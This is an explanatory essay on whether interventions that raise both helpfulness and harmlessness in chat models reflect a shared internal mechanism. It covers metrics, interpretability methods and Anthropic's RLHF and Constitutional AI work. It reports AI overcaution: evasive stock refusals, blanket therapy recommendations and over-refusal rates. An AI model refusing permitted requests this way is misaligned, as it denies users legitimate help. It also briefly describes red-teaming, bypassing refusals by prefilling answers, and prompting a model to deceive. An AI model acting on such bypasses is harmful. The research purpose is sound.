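# Are harmlessness and helpfulness gains from the same intervention evidence of a shared mechanism?

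## Helpfulness, harmlessness and the tools for looking inside a model

Companies train chat assistants built on large language models to be helpful and harmless. Helpfulness is how well a response serves the user's request. Harmlessness, or safety, is how well it avoids causing or assisting harm. The two goals can conflict, as when an assistant refuses to help a user plan a robbery, but some changes to a model raise the scores for both.

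A change in training can make a model's harmful answers rarer and also lead users to prefer the new version. Concluding that safety and quality are the same thing inside the model requires separate evidence. In August 2025, OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* reported that the safety training behind its GPT-5 model had improved both safety and helpfulness over an older method, but OpenAI made no claim there about the model's internals.

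The claim of a shared mechanism is that training produces both gains through the same internal component, so that holding this component fixed would remove both. If so, the two gains should continue to occur together on new kinds of request and under further training. If instead the training improved two unrelated parts of the network, or the tests counted one change twice, further training could raise one score and lower the other. A laboratory that wrongly believed in a shared mechanism might track only helpfulness and assume that safety would follow.

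### Measuring the two goals

Researchers can measure either helpfulness or harmlessness by asking people to compare responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid workers to chat with a model and pick one of two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness conversations, they picked the more helpful and honest response. In separate "red-teaming" conversations, they tried to provoke the model into doing harm and picked the more harmful response. The researchers then reversed these choices to get harmlessness preferences. They gave the workers no fixed definition of helpfulness or harmlessness. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

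Comparisons between whole models yield Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. A model that leads another by D points should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their comparisons, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64%. Each model gets separate Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Both scores are relative to other models, so a high harmlessness score does not measure how often the model helps people do harm.

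Rates provide more direct evidence on that question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model reports two of them. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests to which the response did not facilitate the requested harm. The over-refusal rate is the share of benign but sensitive requests that the model declined. With no operator instructions before the conversation, Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign requests and responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful ones. The earlier Claude Opus 5 refused 0.09% of the benign requests and responded harmlessly to 96.34% of the harmful ones. Adding the instructions that Anthropic's consumer site uses, without changing the network, raised Fable 5.1's harmless response rate to 99.53% and its over-refusal rate to 0.34%.

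The grading matters too. Anthropic grades responses to harmful requests conservatively, and its evaluation flagged many that discouraged drug use but contained procedural detail a user might well have found helpful.

Harmlessness and helpfulness measures are linked by how they count refusals, whatever is happening inside the model. "I can't help with that" counts as a harmless response to a harmful request and as an over-refusal when the request is benign. Bai and colleagues suspected that a model could get a very good harmlessness score with replies like "I can't answer that", since it would only need to learn to recognise harmful requests. A model that refused everything would score 100% on both rates, making it harmless but useless. More caution across the board therefore tends to improve the harmlessness rate and worsen the over-refusal rate, and less caution does the reverse. A general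 shift in willingness to answer cannot by itself improve both.

Models from different developers do not line up along a single scale of caution, however. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 models whose weights are public. They computed the over-refusal rate as the probability of a refusal given a benign prompt, and the harmful compliance rate as the probability of unsafe content given a toxic one. Two of their benchmarks target over-refusal. XSTest pairs safe requests with unsafe ones of matching structure, and OR-Bench contains benign requests that look risky on the surface. These are some of the OR-Bench results:

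| Model | Harmful compliance rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |

Llama and DeepSeek look like the two ends of a trade-off, but Qwen does well on both measures and Airavata does badly on both. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032. With so few models, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible (the standard 95% interval is roughly −0.46 to 0.41), and a comparison between developers cannot show what one intervention does inside one model. Al Hasan and Biswas had two AI models judge the responses. The over-refusal figures were highly stable between judges, but the verdicts on harmful compliance differed substantially, so the safety half of a reported joint gain is less reliable than the helpfulness half.

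### From text to activations

Nearly all current assistants are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. The network first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vector then passes up through the layers, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step roughly as follows:

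new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text, and the feed-forward block then transforms what has accumulated at each token separately. After the last layer, the network converts the resulting vector into probabilities for the next token. Activations are the numbers the network computes along the way, and the residual stream is the running total. Because layers add to this total rather than overwrite it, a vector that an experimenter inserts at a middle layer generally persists into the later layers.

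A neuron is one unit in the middle layer of a feed-forward block. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a nonlinearity, and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the residual stream. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to infer a neuron's function from its activity. So even if helpfulness and harmlessness both depend on the same neuron, it may have a separate function for each.

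For this reason, researchers often work with directions instead. A direction is a vector in activation space along which some property or behaviour varies, and it can involve thousands of neurons. Researchers use how far an activation extends along the direction to estimate how strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues consider the idea that concepts correspond to directions a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list several counterexamples.

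### Finding, adding and removing a direction

The commonest recipe for finding a direction is the difference in means. Take two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest, record the activations at one layer and one token position, average each set and subtract:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and every token position after the instruction. They then chose the candidate vector that best switched refusal on and off while otherwise disturbing the model little.

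Steering means adding such a vector to the activations while the model runs: x′ = x + r. Removing the direction, a form of ablation, takes a projection. Let u be the vector r rescaled to length one. Then

x′ = x − (u · x) u

where u · x is the amount of x that lies along the direction.

Two dimensions are enough to see what happens. Say two harmful prompts give the activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), with mean (4, 5), and two harmless prompts give (0, 2) and (2, 0), with mean (1, 1). The difference is r = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). Now a new prompt arrives with activation x = (2, 6). Its component along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6, and removing it leaves

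(2, 6) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.6, 1.2)

The result has no component along u, and the part of x at right angles to u is unchanged. Steering moves a harmless prompt from (1, 2) to (4, 6), which raises its component along u from 2.2 to 7.2.

The example also shows two problems. First, the harmless prompts average 1.4 along u, not zero, so the projection pushes an activation past the typical harmless value into a range the model may rarely occupy. An alternative, mean ablation, substitutes the average over a dataset. Second, a difference in means picks up every average difference between the two sets of prompts. If the harmful prompts are also shorter or blunter, r will partly reflect length and bluntness as well as harm.

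An experimenter can also zero a single neuron or a whole attention head, instead of ablating a direction, and see which behaviour fails. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend activation patching as a more controlled method. It replaces some activations with those from another run or another model. In their example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one layer's activations with the saved ones. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that layer handles the identity of the landmark. Anything the two prompts share, such as being English sentences about a location, stays constant.

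Researchers test whether activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour by copying them from a run that shows it into one that does not. They test whether the activations are necessary by copying in the other direction. The two tests can give different answers. For example, if either of two components can trigger a refusal alone, disabling just one changes nothing because the other still works, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Real networks do contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of what the disabled component had contributed.

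A patch that changes behaviour proves less than people often assume. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats it as evidence of one sufficient way to change the behaviour, not of a necessary or unique mechanism. Finding a vector that raises both helpfulness and harmlessness scores when added therefore doesn't establish a shared mechanism. That would require both gains from the original intervention to disappear when the corresponding component is held fixed.

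Sparse autoencoders help researchers choose what to patch or ablate. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to represent a model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. One half converts an activation into feature strengths, most of them zero, and the other half multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds the results to rebuild the activation. Many features are interpretable, and an experimenter can subtract one much as in the projection above. Barez and colleagues warn that many of these features may still play no causal role.

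### Reading information and using it

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested how far the information that probes can detect differs from the information that models use.

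Researchers instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct model to answer deceptively when labeling factual statements True or False. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with an existing probe for truth, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to the feature. Only two features were in the top 16 of both lists. Removing features from the top of both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

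Part of this result comes from the selection, since the overlapping features were chosen partly because the answer was sensitive to them. The gap also narrowed, to 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the rest. The lower figure is more informative, because it means that features that contributed heavily to an accurate probe had little influence on the model's answers. The flips also did not make the model more honest, since nearly all of them went from True to False whether or not the statement was true.

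The same caution applies when an intervention improves both harmlessness and helpfulness. If a probe for harm and a probe for response quality had the same direction, that direction would be a candidate for a shared mechanism. Someone would still have to remove it and score both behaviours.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a shared component does not exist. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations of the image patches containing the objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from those image patches, but patching their activations no longer affected the answer.

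## What can make both scores rise, and how to tell the explanations apart

Suppose a company gives a chat assistant extra training. Afterwards, users rate its answers to medical questions more highly, and it gives fewer harmful ones. At least five explanations fit these results, and several can be true at once.

One component may drive both gains. For example, training may have made the model better at recognizing dangerous requests. The model might now answer a parent's question about a child's paracetamol dose that it used to refuse, and refuse a disguised question about poisoning that it used to answer. The gains would then share a mechanism, and both should vanish if an experimenter holds harm recognition at its old level.

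One gain may instead cause the other. A model that recalls drug doses more accurately is more useful, and its answers also injure fewer people. In that case, any other method of making the answers more accurate, such as pasting a table of doses into the prompt, should make them safer too. But teaching the model to refuse questions about poisoning would make it safer without making it more accurate.

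The training may also have changed two separate components. If half of the examples were well-organised answers and half were refusals of dangerous requests, the model could have learned two unrelated behaviours. Retraining without one half would then remove only the gain that half produced.

Both scores may also rise because the starting model was badly tuned. If a model refuses half of all medical questions but answers some about poisoning, almost any competent retraining will make it both more helpful and less harmful. If this is the reason, quite different interventions should produce similar joint gains, and the original intervention should achieve little, or force a trade-off, in a model that started out better tuned. This explanation doesn't specify which components changed, so it can be true alongside any of the others.

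The remaining possibility is a measurement flaw that affects both scores. If the graders for both goals prefer long, polite answers, training that makes answers longer and politer will raise both scores. If this explains the gains, they should disappear when researchers compare answers of equal length and tone, or use graders without that preference.

### Conflicting goals can still improve together

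A short piece of mathematics shows why a joint gain is weak evidence for a shared mechanism. Describe a small change to a model as a vector d, which lists how far each adjustable quantity moves. The gradient g_H lists how fast helpfulness rises as each quantity increases, and g_S does the same for harmlessness. For small changes,

change in helpfulness ≈ g_H · d

change in harmlessness ≈ g_S · d

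The goals conflict when g_H · g_S is negative, because the change that raises one score fastest then lowers the other. Take a model with only two adjustable components, where g_H = (1, 0) and g_S = (−0.6, 0.8). The product is −0.6, so the goals conflict. Now try d = (0.1, 0.2):

helpfulness: 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.1

harmlessness: −0.6 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.1

Both scores rose by the same amount. Increasing the first component helped users but reduced safety by 0.06. Increasing the second raised safety by 0.16, which more than offset that loss.

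Such a d exists unless one gradient is zero or the two point in exactly opposite directions. One example is a small step along the sum of the two gradients, after each is rescaled to length one. This step raises each score in proportion to 1 + c, where c is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, and 1 + c is positive for every angle below 180 degrees. A small random change raises both scores with probability (180° − angle) / 360°, which is about 15% in the example and 25% for gradients at right angles. Training should succeed much more often because it is a directed search.

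When the gradients of the two scores point in opposite directions, no small change can raise both scores to first order. The model may then already be on its trade-off curve, with the best harmlessness available at its level of helpfulness. So if a small change raises both scores, the starting model was off the curve, at least for the quantities that the training could adjust.

A shared mechanism also doesn't guarantee a joint gain. Suppose that both goals depend only on the model's willingness to answer, and that increasing this setting by 0.1 raises helpfulness by 0.1 and lowers harmlessness by 0.1. The gradients are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and no change to the setting can raise both scores, even though the goals share their whole mechanism. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) attributes part of the conflict between the goals to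 shared neurons of roughly this kind. A joint gain is neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared mechanism, so researchers need other tests.

### Correlation and overlap

The weakest test is to compare many models, as Al Hasan and Biswas did, and check whether the more helpful ones are also more harmless. Even a strong correlation would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since a developer with more money and better data may improve both.

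Overlap is a better test because it is measured inside the model. Researchers rank neurons by their importance for each goal, select the top neurons for each, and divide the number in both groups by the number in either. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. In a network of ten layers with 1,000 neurons each, two random selections of 1,000 neurons would have about 100 in common out of 1,900, an overlap of 5%. But the top neurons for both goals might all lie in the last two layers, 500 in each, perhaps because activations there are larger. Two random selections of 500 neurons from one of those layers would have about 250 in common out of 750, so the overlap expected by chance would be 33%.

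Tanwar and Atanasova measured a neuron overlap of about 50%, compared with a layer-matched baseline of 30%. Matching by layer does not account for neurons that are active on almost any text. For those, a useful comparison is the overlap with an unrelated task, such as answering trivia questions. Even a large overlap does not show whether the two goals require the shared neurons to move in the same direction.

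### Ablation and dissociation

Ablation is stronger evidence because the experimenter intervenes. If removing a component damages one behaviour and spares another, the result is a single dissociation. It suggests that the behaviours rely on separate mechanisms, but a common alternative explanation is that one is more fragile. Suppose that writing good code and writing polite replies both draw on one general resource, and that code needs it at 80% of full strength while politeness needs only 30%. Damage that reduces the resource to 50% would ruin the code and leave the politeness intact.

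Damage to that resource, however severe, could not ruin politeness and spare code. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which removing component A damages behaviour X but not Y, and removing component B damages Y but not X. Each behaviour must then need something that the other can do without, though the two may still share many other components.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found a double dissociation between producing harmful answers and refusing to. They pruned selected weights in the network by setting them to zero. Pruning the weights that support harmful answers greatly reduced those answers and left the ability to refuse intact, and pruning the weights that support refusal did the reverse.

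In the researchers' controls, neither random weights of similar size nor the weights ranked just below the selected ones reproduced the effect on harmful answers. The researchers also applied the method to factual knowledge and could not separate it from other abilities in the same way. If the method had separated everything they tried, separating harm would have been weak evidence about harm in particular.

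Refusals can hide a dissociation, as one of their findings shows. After the pruning, models often refused even when asked only to explain why a request was harmful or to detect whether it was. Under simple scoring, they appeared to have lost those abilities too. When the researchers bypassed the refusal by supplying the opening words of the answer, both abilities turned out to be largely intact. Experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness are especially prone to this problem because a refusal changes both scores, whatever else the model can do.

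Researchers can also mistake one shared mechanism for two separate ones. If both behaviours depend on one setting but need different values of it, lowering the setting breaks one behaviour and raising it breaks the other. Reported as separate manipulations, these changes would look like a double dissociation. Removing two distinct components is safer than moving one component in two directions.

Another limit of ablation is that it can show that a behaviour needs a component, but not that a *gain* came from it. Removing a component that the model needs for every fluent sentence will lower both scores, even if the training never altered that component. Orgad and colleagues also state explicitly that they showed necessity, not sufficiency. Keeping only the weights they identified and zeroing the rest makes the model collapse.

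### Holding a component at its old value

To test where a gain came from, an experimenter can let the intervention change everything except one component. This is activation patching from the old model into the new one, after which researchers score the responses again. The mediated share measures how much of the gain this removes:

mediated share = 1 − (gain with the component held fixed / total gain)

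A share of 1 means the whole gain passed through the component, and 0 means none did. Each score has its own share. The calculation is a form of causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that bypasses it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) uses this framework to survey research on the internals of language models.

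An experimenter can instead restore the component's old weights, which is easier than overwriting its activations. This tests whether training stored its change in the component, whereas overwriting activations tests whether the effect passes through it. The results can differ because a component with its old weights still receives altered inputs from earlier layers and may pass their effects on.

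The table works through the medical assistant, with invented numbers. In every case the training raised helpfulness by 10 points and harmlessness by 9.

| Causal structure | Component held at its old value | Helpfulness gain left | Harmlessness gain left | Mediated shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared component | Harm recognition | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| Knock-on effect | Recall of doses | 0 | 1.8 | 1.0 and 0.8 |
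| Separate components | Organisation of answers | 1 | 9 | 0.9 and 0 |
| Separate components | Refusal of dangerous requests | 10 | 0.9 | 0 and 0.9 |
| Badly tuned start | Amount of safety advice | 0 | 0 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Shared measurement flaw | Length of answers | 0 | 0 | 1.0 and 1.0 |

Researchers can use the mediated share to identify the case with separate components, because no single component then has a high share for both scores. The other four structures look similar on this measure. To recognise a knock-on effect, researchers have to improve the recall of doses another way and see whether harm also falls. To detect a measurement flaw, they need new graders, because a component inside the model can control both scores by controlling response length, and helpfulness and harmlessness themselves may not have changed.

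The badly tuned start deserves a closer look, because it shows that even a perfect mediated share does not guarantee that the gains will continue together. Let c be the amount of safety advice in an answer. A little advice pleases users and a lot annoys them, while the safety graders want somewhat more than users do:

helpfulness = −10 (c − 1)²

harmlessness = −3 (c − 2)²

The starting model gives no advice, so c = 0 and the scores are −10 and −12. Training that moves c to 1 raises them to 0 and −3, so changing this one component produces both gains in the table, 10 and 9. If the company trains the model further in the same direction, to c = 2, harmlessness rises by another 3 points and helpfulness falls by 10.

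A share can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In the earlier gradient example, both scores rose by 0.1. Holding the first component fixed leaves d = (0, 0.2), which leaves helpfulness unchanged and raises harmlessness by 0.16. The mediated shares are 1 − 0 / 0.1 = 1 for helpfulness and 1 − 0.16 / 0.1 = −0.6 for harmlessness. The negative share means that the change in the first component reduced harmlessness while another component raised it by more, which can't be seen from the final scores alone.

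Shares for different components also need not add up to 1. If a gain occurs only when two components change together, holding either one fixed removes all of it, so each has a share of 1. If either change is enough alone, as with the backups described earlier, each has a share of 0. Patching in the other direction, from the new model into the old, reveals both situations. Because the share is a ratio, it becomes unreliable when the total gain is small. If the gain is 2 points, give or take 1, we can't conclude that 80% of it passed through a particular component.

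### When holding a direction fixed misleads

The component is often a single direction in activation space, not a whole neuron or layer. Holding a direction fixed uses the projection from the previous section. If v is a vector of length one along the direction, the experimenter changes the new activation to

x′ = x_new + (v · x_old − v · x_new) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this operation can change a model's behaviour even when the model does not normally use the direction. This happens when v mixes a direction in which the activations vary but have no effect on later layers with one in which they normally stay constant but would affect later layers if they changed.

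A case with two numbers makes this concrete. Suppose that the rest of the network reads only the second number in an activation. Before training the activation was (−1, 0) and afterwards it is (1, 0). The number that matters is 0 both times, so this component contributed nothing to any gain. Now hold the direction v = (0.707, 0.707) at its old value. The projection was −0.707 and is now 0.707, so the experimenter adds −1.414 × (0.707, 0.707), which is about (−1, −1), and gets

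(1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1)

The second number is now −1, a value it didn't have before or after training. If a negative value makes answers worse and less safe, both scores drop, and the formula gives a large mediated share for a component that contributed to neither gain.

Makelov and colleagues found this in a real model. The model's task was to work out which of two named people is the recipient in a sentence. Using an optimisation method, they found a direction in one feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had concluded that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They argue that such directions probably exist in most feed-forward layers between two components that exchange information. The same mathematics may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing weights in a layer where the model does not appear to store it.

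The risk is greatest when researchers search for a direction that produces the effect they want. They may well find a vector that moves helpfulness and harmlessness together, even in a layer that had nothing to do with the original joint gain. Makelov and colleagues argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to this problem, and they validated one such direction with additional experiments on the mechanism. A simple first check is to hold the entire component fixed. In the example above, that restores (−1, 0), so the second number stays at 0 and the apparent effect disappears.

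### Splitting the change, and trying it on new data

A still more demanding test is to split the intervention itself into parts. If one part of a weight change or steering vector produces the helpfulness gain and the rest produces the harmlessness gain, each gain could have occurred without the other.

In the gradient example, the change (0.1, 0.2) is the sum of (0.1, 0.075) and (0, 0.125). The first part raises helpfulness by 0.1 and doesn't change harmlessness, since −0.6 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.075 = 0. The second raises harmlessness by 0.1 and doesn't change helpfulness.

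For small changes, a clean split like this exists whenever the two gradients are not exactly parallel, and in a network with billions of weights they almost never are. By the strictest standard, then, almost no joint gain comes from a single indivisible mechanism. A researcher who tries enough splits on one set of prompts will find one that works on those prompts, partly by fitting their peculiarities.

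The strongest evidence comes from specifying the shared component, or the split into separate ones, in advance and then testing it on new kinds of request, with new graders, and after further training. If one component produces both gains, it should do so wherever they appear, and when one gain fails to transfer, the other should usually fail too. If the gains have different sources, some new dataset should show one without the other.

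Overlap between the old and new data weakens a transfer test. Before Orgad and colleagues pruned weights identified from one type of harm and tested the model on another, they removed the prompts that belonged to both. For example, a request for malware that steals personal data could not be used as a malware prompt when testing transfer to privacy violations. Pruning for one type of harm still substantially reduced the others. A test of joint gains needs the same filtering, because a borderline medical question could easily appear in both the helpfulness and harmlessness data.

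### What counts as the same mechanism

Each of these tests except the comparison across models requires choosing how to divide the model into parts, and the result can depend on that choice. Every word a model writes passes through its last layer, so holding that layer's entire output at its old value removes every gain, and both mediated shares are trivially 1. At the level of single weights, two gains will almost never depend on exactly the same set. A claim about a shared mechanism is informative when the component is small enough that holding it fixed preserves the model's other improvements, and when random components of the same size have much lower mediated shares.

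Between these extremes, a coarse description of the mechanism and a finer one can both be right. Harm recognition might act as a single variable, in the sense that one number predicts whether the model will refuse, and still consist of separate detectors for poisons and weapons. Under the theory of causal abstraction, the coarse description is accurate if changing its variable "the model judges this request dangerous" has the same effect in the description as the corresponding change to the activations has in the network. The finer description is still useful because it predicts that further training on medical questions alone might improve the poison detector and leave the weapon detector unchanged.

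Neurons raise the same difficulty, because a neuron that responds to unrelated concepts may serve each goal in a different way. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems to have two functions if judged by these unrelated inputs, but it has one if judged by its output, because it adds the word "John" in both contexts. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

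In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for neurons with arbitrary mixtures of functions. Preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B found one main job in about 90% of cases, often with small, related secondary ones. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents this as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the figure depends on what counts as a single job. If it is roughly right, finding the same neuron involved in both gains would be stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than many researchers have assumed, though one would still need to check that the intervention worked through that neuron.

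Researchers cannot yet fully explain how a model works. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but this has proven difficult. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal, arguing that small models which researchers understand thoroughly could reveal patterns that recur in larger ones, but it concedes that full understanding may not be possible.

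Some newer tools work at a much coarser level. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn an activation into a written description and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Such a tool might give the same description, perhaps that the user seems to be in danger, for a response that became more helpful and one that became safer. That would be a good lead, but an experimenter would still have to test it by intervening on whatever the description refers to, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful explanations.

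Researchers can explain a joint gain without fully explaining the model. If harm recognition accounts for 90% of each gain, on new data and with independent graders, they can report that figure and leave the other 10% unexplained.

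## Training on human preferences for both goals, and the trade-off curve it produced

Anthropic's 2022 experiment produced gains in both helpfulness and harmlessness, but also a trade-off between them. Bai and colleagues trained language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the network's adjustable weights), on the two sets of human choices described earlier. The first batch of data had about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

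Their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. First, a reward model learns to score responses in a way that predicts people's choices. If responses A and B get the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Then the assistant writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A small penalty discourages large changes from the assistant's starting behavior. The reward is a single number, so the assistant gets no separate signals for helpfulness and harmlessness.

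Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistants as both more helpful and less harmful than the models Anthropic started from. But an assistant trained only on the helpfulness data was even more helpful, and much easier to provoke into giving harmful responses.

### Therapy for everyone

Earlier in the project, many of the assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. The assistant's responses to red-team prompts scored near the top of the range in the human comparison data, which left little room for improvement, while its scores on ordinary requests were unremarkable.

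They traced the imbalance to how they had collected the data. Red-teamers picked the more harmful response at each turn, so the reward model's training data contained many examples of what to avoid but few of a harmful request handled well, for instance by explaining the danger and talking the user out of it. The assistants therefore had little chance to learn anything better than a flat refusal.

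The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. By shifting the balance between the goals, they could also train assistants that avoided almost every sensitive topic, or ones that almost always engaged. A model with one general setting for caution would behave this way, but so would a model that had learned two separate habits, answering and deflecting, if the mix of prompts determined which one dominated.

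### What changed with size

To study the conflict more closely, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data, always with 42,000 comparisons. Reward models trained on only one kind of data scored far below the 50% expected from guessing when tested on the other. This means that the more helpful response was often the more harmful one, as one would expect for requests like help with a robbery.

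Reward models trained on a mixture could do well on both, and large ones coped better with an uneven mixture. In one test, the researchers multiplied the penalty for harmlessness errors by a factor λ:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. The training also reduced the general ability of assistants with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, whereas larger assistants improved on most standard language tests.

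The researchers suggest that a reward model may first classify the request and then score the response by the matching standard, and that larger models may classify better. If so, the two goals would have separate scoring rules but share the classification step. Limiting a large model to a small model's classification accuracy should then make it less accurate on both goals. Nobody has reported that test on these models. Large models are also better at most things, so the two gains could have separate causes.

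The activations contain the information such a step would need. The researchers measured how far each prompt's activations were from those typical of helpfulness requests. In the middle layers of the largest model, a random red-team prompt was further away than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. A detector given ten harmful examples ranked such pairs correctly 94% of the time. As with any probe, this does not show that the model uses the information.

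Training one network for two purposes does not always cause a conflict. When the researchers added human judgments of summaries to the training data, large reward models did as well on all the goals as models trained on each dataset alone. So the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness must come from what the two goals require. It can still involve shared neurons, as Tanwar and Atanasova found in reward models trained on Anthropic's data.

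### Replacing the red-teamers with a model

Later in 2022, Anthropic tried to get rid of the evasive replies. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human choices about harmlessness with a model's choices.

The researchers began with an assistant trained only to be helpful. It answered provocative prompts, criticised each answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. In one example, the assistant first recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then revised its answer to advise against the break-in as an invasion of privacy that could lead to legal trouble. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of responses to harmful prompts, and another model picked the better of each pair according to one of 16 principles. The researchers trained a reward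 model on these 182,831 choices and 135,296 human choices about helpfulness, and used it in a final round of reinforcement learning.

The researchers plotted harmlessness against helpfulness, in Elo points, at successive stages of training. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained with AI feedback were less harmful than those trained with human feedback, so the trade-off curve seemed to have moved outward.

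The human-feedback and AI-feedback models differed in more than the source of their feedback. Anthropic now told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, but the older human data had probably favored evasive responses, so the human-feedback models were in effect judged by a different standard from the one used to train them. They also started from a plain pretrained model, while the AI-feedback models started from the version already fine-tuned on rewritten answers.

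The new instructions noticeably affected the results. Late in training, the harmlessness Elo of the model trained on human feedback for both goals fell, even though the model became steadily less harmful on a separate scale of absolute harmfulness from 0 to 4. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive and that raters penalized this. If so, some of the distance between the curves reflects how the models refused rather than how harmful they were.

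The two goals also conflicted under this method. Each round of rewriting raised an answer's harmlessness score but lowered its score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. With too much training, the assistant again used stock phrases, telling people who sent red-team prompts "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### How to read a trade-off curve

A model's trade-off curve is the best harmlessness available at each level of helpfulness. Training can move the model along this curve, bring it up to the curve from below, or shift the curve itself.

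A hypothetical assistant gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those above a threshold. Scores for benign and harmful requests each follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for benign requests and 2 for harmful ones.

| Assistant | Benign requests answered | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 1 | 84% | 84% |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 69% | 93% |
| Threshold at 1.5 | 93% | 69% |
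| Threshold at 1, but a coin toss decides half of all requests | 67% | 67% |
| Sharper recognition: harmful mean 3, threshold at 1.5 | 93% | 93% |
| Threshold at 1, plus two separate lists | 93% | 93% |

The first three assistants lie on one curve, because changing the threshold only trades one score for the other. The fourth lies below it. Removing the coin toss raises both of its scores by 17 points, although it recognises harm no better than before.

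The last two assistants have moved beyond the old curve to the same point, so an observer who sees only the two scores cannot tell them apart. One recognises harm better, which is a shared mechanism. The other uses two lists, one to catch 58% of the harmful requests it used to miss and another to allow 58% of the benign requests it used to refuse. Deleting the first list lowers its refusal rate on harmful requests back to 84% but does not change how it handles benign ones.

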